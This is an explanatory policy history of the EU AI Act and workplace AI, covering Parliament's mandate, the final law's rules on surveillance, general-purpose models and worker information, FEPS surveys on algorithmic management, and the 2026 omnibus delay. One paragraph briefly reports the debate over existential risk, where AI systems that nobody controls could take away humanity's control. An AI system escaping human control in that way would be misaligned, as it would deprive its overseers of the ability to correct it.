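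Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, was more sceptical about treating AI as a special case. In The Progressive Post's *Future-proofing AI* (2023), she argued that it makes no difference to someone harmed by a wrong decision whether a sophisticated algorithm or a simple spreadsheet produced it, and that the decision needs correcting either way. Many existing laws apply to AI, and she thought that understanding and integrating them was as important as adding new ones.

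Parliament's mandate instead narrowed the definition of AI. It dropped the Commission's list of techniques, which had included ordinary statistics, and defined AI as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy. Parliament explained in a recital that the definition should distinguish AI from "simpler software systems". If two employers chose whom to make redundant, one with a machine-learning model and the other with a crude spreadsheet formula, only the first would have had to consult and assess the impact under the mandate, though the second might treat people just as unfairly. Defenders of the narrower definition usually argue that complex systems are harder to check and explain, and that a law covering every spreadsheet would be unworkable. Dignum's argument probably supports general rules on automated decisions better than it supports a wider AI Act.

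Dignum also argued that the risk of generative models depends on their use, since summarising a newspaper article is much less dangerous than giving medical advice. This is hard to reconcile with duties that apply to a foundation model before anyone has decided how to use it. One defence of Parliament's approach is that a company building a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot easily inspect the training data or fix the model's faults. Dignum partly accepted this. She wanted preconditions for releasing AI systems, including transparency requirements and audits, and pointed out that pharmaceutical companies may not sell medicines without many tests.

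On existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its future, Dignum wrote that AI "is not out of control" and that the problem was society losing control over the organisations that develop and exploit it. She offered little argument for this, and both dangers could be real, because developers whom nobody controls might also build systems that nobody controls. She also disagreed with the magazine's introduction, which opened with the fear that an AI arms race could "wreak havoc on society". She thought the arms race narrative did damage because it implied a single finish line and discouraged the slow work of exploring consequences and improving the rules.

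The social scientist Bonn Juego raised a more basic objection, that a debate about risk levels left out the question of representation. In an article that shares its main title, *Regulating AI*, with The Progressive Post's dossier, he asked "regulation for whom and by whom?" He argued that policymakers treat workers as passive recipients of technology, although workers build it and supply the data it runs on. He wanted workers to help design AI systems, bargain over their introduction and influence which tasks employers automate.

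Juego did not discuss the mandate's provisions, but his criticism applies to it fairly well. Parliament kept the risk levels and let workers' representatives comment on a system after an employer had decided it wanted one, by which time the vendor has usually settled how the system works. His criticism is less fair to the rest of the text, which required the Commission to consult unions and employers' organisations, where relevant, before changing the high-risk list, and called for balanced representation in the writing of technical standards.

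He also warned of regulatory capture, in which the companies a law is meant to control come to shape it. He wrote that large technology firms had the data, money and market power to influence the rules early, and that the Commission should not extend to them its habit of leaving corporate responsibility to voluntary measures. He gave no example from the AI Act, but the ETUC complained that private business interests dominated the writing of its standards and that Parliament had called for balance without providing the means to achieve it. The significant risk test raises a similar concern, since a large vendor can pay lawyers to write a persuasive notification, and an understaffed authority has three months to answer it.

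Dignum and Juego agreed that a few companies had too much power and that regulation could help innovation, but they disagreed about the remedy. Dignum wanted audits, technical requirements and perhaps a required level of expertise for users, which experts could largely manage without unions. For Juego, this would leave the main problem unsolved, because workers would still have no say in what the experts checked for. He also wanted new frameworks for AI as a "revolutionary technology", while Dignum stressed the laws that already applied.

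Of the three contributors, Juego came closest to FEPS's 2021 study, which had also argued that workers' representatives should take part in decisions about technology. But he went much further, calling for internationalist unions as a counterweight to "Big Tech oligarchs". Nothing in the dossier indicates that FEPS adopted that view.

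## June 2023 to 2026: the final law and the call for separate rules on workplace AI

The trilogue ended with a deal on 9 December 2023. The final law gave the S&D Group less than the text Parliament had voted for in June. It kept a ban on emotion recognition at work and the clause protecting national labour law. But it let police use live facial recognition in some cases and replaced the employer's duty to consult workers' representatives with a duty to inform them. By the end of 2024, Benifei and FEPS were calling for a separate law on AI at work.

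### The compromise on surveillance

Article 5 restored the three exceptions for live identification that Parliament had deleted: finding victims and missing people, preventing attacks and other threats to life, and tracing suspects. However, the negotiators tightened the Commission's conditions. A suspect's alleged crime must be on a list of 16 and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. The police must also normally assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system beforehand. In an emergency they can start before a court or an independent authority approves the search, but they must request approval within 24 hours.

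The ban applies only to law enforcement, whereas Parliament's version would also have covered others, such as shopping centres. The final law also lets police search recordings for a missing person without connecting the disappearance to a crime, which Parliament's version would not have allowed.

Amnesty International called the deal a devastating global precedent. It argued that no safeguards could prevent the harm facial recognition does to human rights, so only a complete ban would do. In the S&D Group's statement on Parliament's final vote (reposted by EU Reporter as *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*), Benifei said the group had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions". In an interview two days later (Baccini's *Benifei*, 2024), he conceded that the law did not contain the total ban Parliament had voted for, but defended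 the exceptions as few, well defined and subject to a magistrate's decision.

Benifei's account makes the exceptions sound narrower than they are. The authority that approves a search need not be a judge. He said the police could never use the terrorism exception pre-emptively, but the law covers a "foreseeable" threat of an attack as well as a present one. His claim that the result was much closer to Parliament's position than to the Commission's is hard to accept for live identification, since Parliament wanted no exceptions and the law has all three that the Commission proposed. He could have pointed out that the exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to allow them, but Amnesty's objection would still stand in those countries, because even an approved search scans every passer-by.

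Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may therefore no longer use voice analysis to estimate an employee's mood from a phone call, an example Benifei gave in 2021. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that guesses someone's mood from the wording of their emails is probably still legal. The negotiators dropped the same ban on emotion recognition for policing and borders.

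### General-purpose models

Parliament's duties for foundation models became Articles 51 to 55, on "general-purpose AI models". All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation and give information about their models to the companies that build on them, though most open-source developers are exempt from these two duties. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" have to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. Parliament's mandate would have required every developer to look for foreseeable risks and involve independent experts.

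Benifei told Baccini that this agreement was "level-headed" and that very strong lobbying had not affected it. He mentioned the French start-up Mistral, which had asked for looser rules and then made a deal with Microsoft. Even if lobbying did not change the text in the last weeks, the duties to manage risk cover far fewer developers than Parliament wanted. In March 2025 Benifei and other members protested that a draft code of practice for these models would make it voluntary to assess some major risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy.

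### A warehouse under the three texts

Suppose a private logistics company buys AI software that scores each warehouse worker on how fast they pick orders. Managers use the scores to decide whose contracts to renew.

| | Proposal (2021) | Mandate (2023) | Final law (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the software high-risk? | Yes | Only if it poses a significant risk | Yes, because it profiles individuals |
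| Who assesses it before sale? | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| What does the employer owe the workforce beforehand? | Nothing | Consultation of representatives, information for workers | Information for both |
| Must the employer assess the impact on rights? | No | Yes | No |
| What can a worker with a bad score do? | Nothing under the Act | Complain to an authority, ask for an explanation | Complain to an authority, ask for an explanation |

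Article 6(3) keeps Parliament's idea that a use listed in Annex III may not be risky enough for the full requirements. It exempts systems that, for example, perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. The vendor must document its reasoning and register the system, but authorities do not get the three months to object that Parliament's mandate would have given them. However, the final law always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Scoring someone's performance is profiling, so vendors of software that does this cannot use the exemption. The loophole that the European Trade Union Confederation complained of in 2023 is therefore much smaller for software that monitors workers, but vendors of other tools can use it with less supervision than Parliament proposed.

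Article 26(7) requires the company to tell the workers affected and their representatives before it starts using the software. The company does not have to consult them, although national law may require it to. Benifei told Baccini that all workers would have to know when their workplace used AI, and that the law provided for the "involvement" of unions and employers' organisations. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and it requires companies only to inform workers and their representatives.

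The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 now applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess a tool that scores its porters, but the logistics company would not. In the statement that EU Reporter reposted, Benifei said that "deployers" would have to carry out the assessment, but did not mention that most private employers are exempt.

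The final law gives the worker some rights that the proposal lacked. Anyone, including a union, can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. Parliament had also wanted people to be able to take the authority to court. A worker who loses a contract partly because of the score can ask the employer to explain the software's role.

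Most of Nogarede's objections from 2021 still apply to this warehouse. The vendor assesses its own product and decides whether its data are "sufficiently representative", a softer standard than the Commission proposed. The maximum fine for breaking the data rules has fallen from 6% of worldwide turnover to 3%. Automated dismissal is still classed as high-risk rather than banned, and no EU body certifies workplace software. The person overseeing the system must have authority and support, but the law still doesn't explicitly protect a team leader who overrules a score.

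The Act is now much less likely to weaken national labour law, because Article 2(11) keeps the mandate's protection for national rules and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. For example, a works council that can veto monitoring software should be able to keep that power.

### FEPS's research in 2024

FEPS returned to co-determination in January 2024 with *Algorithms by and for the Workers*, a study by Bonn Juego, Tereza Østbø Kuldova and Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk. In The Progressive Post the year before, Juego had criticised the debate about risk levels. Oosterwijk was FEPS's digital policy analyst. The study drew on earlier research and on consultations with trade unions, policymakers and others. It argued that existing policies and institutions could deal only to a limited extent with fast technical change, and proposed institutionalising co-determination so that workers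 could take an active part in that change.

In June, *Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024) added a survey of members of five unions in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. It concentrated on warehouses and customer service, where the researchers expected algorithmic management to be common. The response rate was 15.3%, and about a quarter of the 6,769 respondents did not finish. The survey asked about eight practices, such as using a computer to allocate tasks, track breaks or measure how fast people work.

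The study's best-known figure is that 76% of respondents believed or were sure that their workplace used at least one of the eight. FEPS's website summary, *Computer in command* (2024), attributes the figure to workers in "sectors like warehousing and telemarketing". This is roughly right, but the sample also included Danish public-sector staff and Norwegian workers in shops, offices, aviation and finance. The researchers chose sectors where they expected to find such software, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole labour market. It also counts fairly ordinary practices, and a system that automatically records working hours and breaks is enough for a respondent to be included. Fewer respondents thought a computer evaluated their performance (40%) or allocated their tasks (34%).

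Respondents who reported more algorithmic management also reported less autonomy, trust and job satisfaction, and more work, stress and fear of losing their jobs. Some of these links disappeared where employees had a lot of influence, which is the most useful result for FEPS's argument. The coefficient linking algorithmic management to autonomy was −0.25 among workers with no influence and 0.06, not statistically different from zero, among those with the most. Trust and job satisfaction followed the same pattern.

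Jensen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for workload, stress or job insecurity, and concluded that co-determination was not enough and that the law should also set limits on health and safety grounds. The evidence for this is weaker than their summary suggests. The coefficient for stress fell from 0.22 to 0.12 where influence was high, but too few respondents had much influence for the survey to show whether the fall was real, so influence may help with stress too. The case for legal limits is still good, since most workers in the survey had little influence.

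The authors acknowledged that their evidence is correlational. Badly run companies may both buy more monitoring software and make their staff miserable, and stressed employees may be more likely to suspect that software is monitoring them. Union members may also be more critical of management than other workers, although this matters less in the Nordic countries, where at least half of employees belong to a union. The authors plausibly expected the effects to be similar or worse in countries with weaker protection, but did not test this. They also discussed an earlier survey of German and Spanish workers, which found mixed results and weak correlations, and suggested that too few of those workers had experienced algorithmic management for the effects to show.

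*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Cox and Oosterwijk, October 2024) brought together case studies from Norway, Sweden and Finland, based mostly on 47 interviews. It recommended that any directive on AI at work give workers' representatives a legal right to "meaningful involvement" in how employers introduce and use these systems. It also recommended that employers carry out the impact assessments in Article 27. Most private employers do not have to do so, and the recommendation would not have much effect unless a new law extended the duty to them.

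### The campaign for a directive

Benifei had made a similar demand in his interview with Baccini on 15 March 2024, two days after Parliament approved the AI Act. He suggested a directive with stricter obligations to involve unions and employers' organisations, along with rules on safety and mandatory training. He said a regulation could not cover everything because the EU lacks full powers over labour matters. A directive sets goals and lets each country write its own rules, which suits a field where national systems differ widely.

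Oosterwijk was more pessimistic that month in Social Europe's *Algorithmic management* (2024). Governments had just blocked the Platform Work Directive, which regulates how companies such as food delivery apps manage their workers, and he doubted that broader rules would do better. The governments agreed to the directive days later, and it became FEPS's main model for a new law. The directive's chapter on algorithmic management requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker. It also lets workers' representatives call in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for.

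Oosterwijk also wrote that there had been no majority in Parliament to recognise the role of trade unions in the AI Act. That is misleading, because 499 members had voted for a negotiating mandate that included consultation of workers' representatives. Negotiators dropped the consultation provision in the trilogue. He may have meant full co-determination, which the mandate never included.

His best example came from Swedish warehouses, where order pickers follow automatic instructions through a headset and cannot refuse one even if the package is too heavy. The high-risk rules might not cover such a headset unless it also monitors workers. This is because the final law kept Parliament's narrower entry on task allocation, which covers only software that assigns tasks based on personal behaviour or characteristics.

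FEPS made the economic case for an Algorithmic Management Directive in early 2025, in an article in The Progressive Post whose writer spoke "as FEPS". The article called the directive "badly needed" and argued that involving workers would make European companies more productive, because workers know how the work is done. It cited the economist Daron Acemoglu on "so-so automation", such as self-checkouts, which replaces workers without raising productivity. FEPS had little evidence of its own for the productivity claim, since its survey did not measure productivity. The article also wrongly described the survey's 76% of respondents as three-quarters of "businesses". By the time a second, more cautious article appeared on 11 February 2025, FEPS was reacting to the Commission's promise of an initiative on algorithmic management. This article explained how the AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform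 Work Directive overlap, and recommended keeping humans in control and using social dialogue.

Employers' organisations such as BusinessEurope object that the GDPR, the AI Act and health and safety law already cover these systems, and that another law would add cost and overlap. FEPS's own survey partly supports them, because Jensen and colleagues wrote that the problem was less the existing rules than the failure to apply and enforce them. But better enforcement would not fill every gap. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets, and that the AI Act does not cover software that doesn't count as AI.

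The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a survey of over 6,000 firms in six countries, found that managers often thought the tools improved their decisions but worried about unclear accountability and workers' health. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment that gives some support to FEPS's economic argument. Consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains, but the experiment covered only three German firms, too few to settle the matter.

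Parliament took up the demand in December 2025 with a resolution asking the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management at work.

### The omnibus and the Quality Jobs Act

The high-risk rules for employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. It postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), names employment among the areas affected. Article 26(7) therefore does not yet require the logistics company to tell its workers about the scoring software. The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025.

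The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies whose expertise Nogarede had questioned in 2021, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service.

The omnibus also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticises the omnibus for making mostly cosmetic changes that only bought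 time.

The separate law that FEPS wanted may come through the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission has been preparing under Roxana Mînzatu, its socialist executive vice-president. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, she hoped at the end of November 2026 that the Commission would adopt the act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Adoption by the Commission would produce only a proposal. Aloisi and De Stefano want the chapter to guarantee collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reported that Susanna Salovaara, who lobbies in Brussels for two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the rules.
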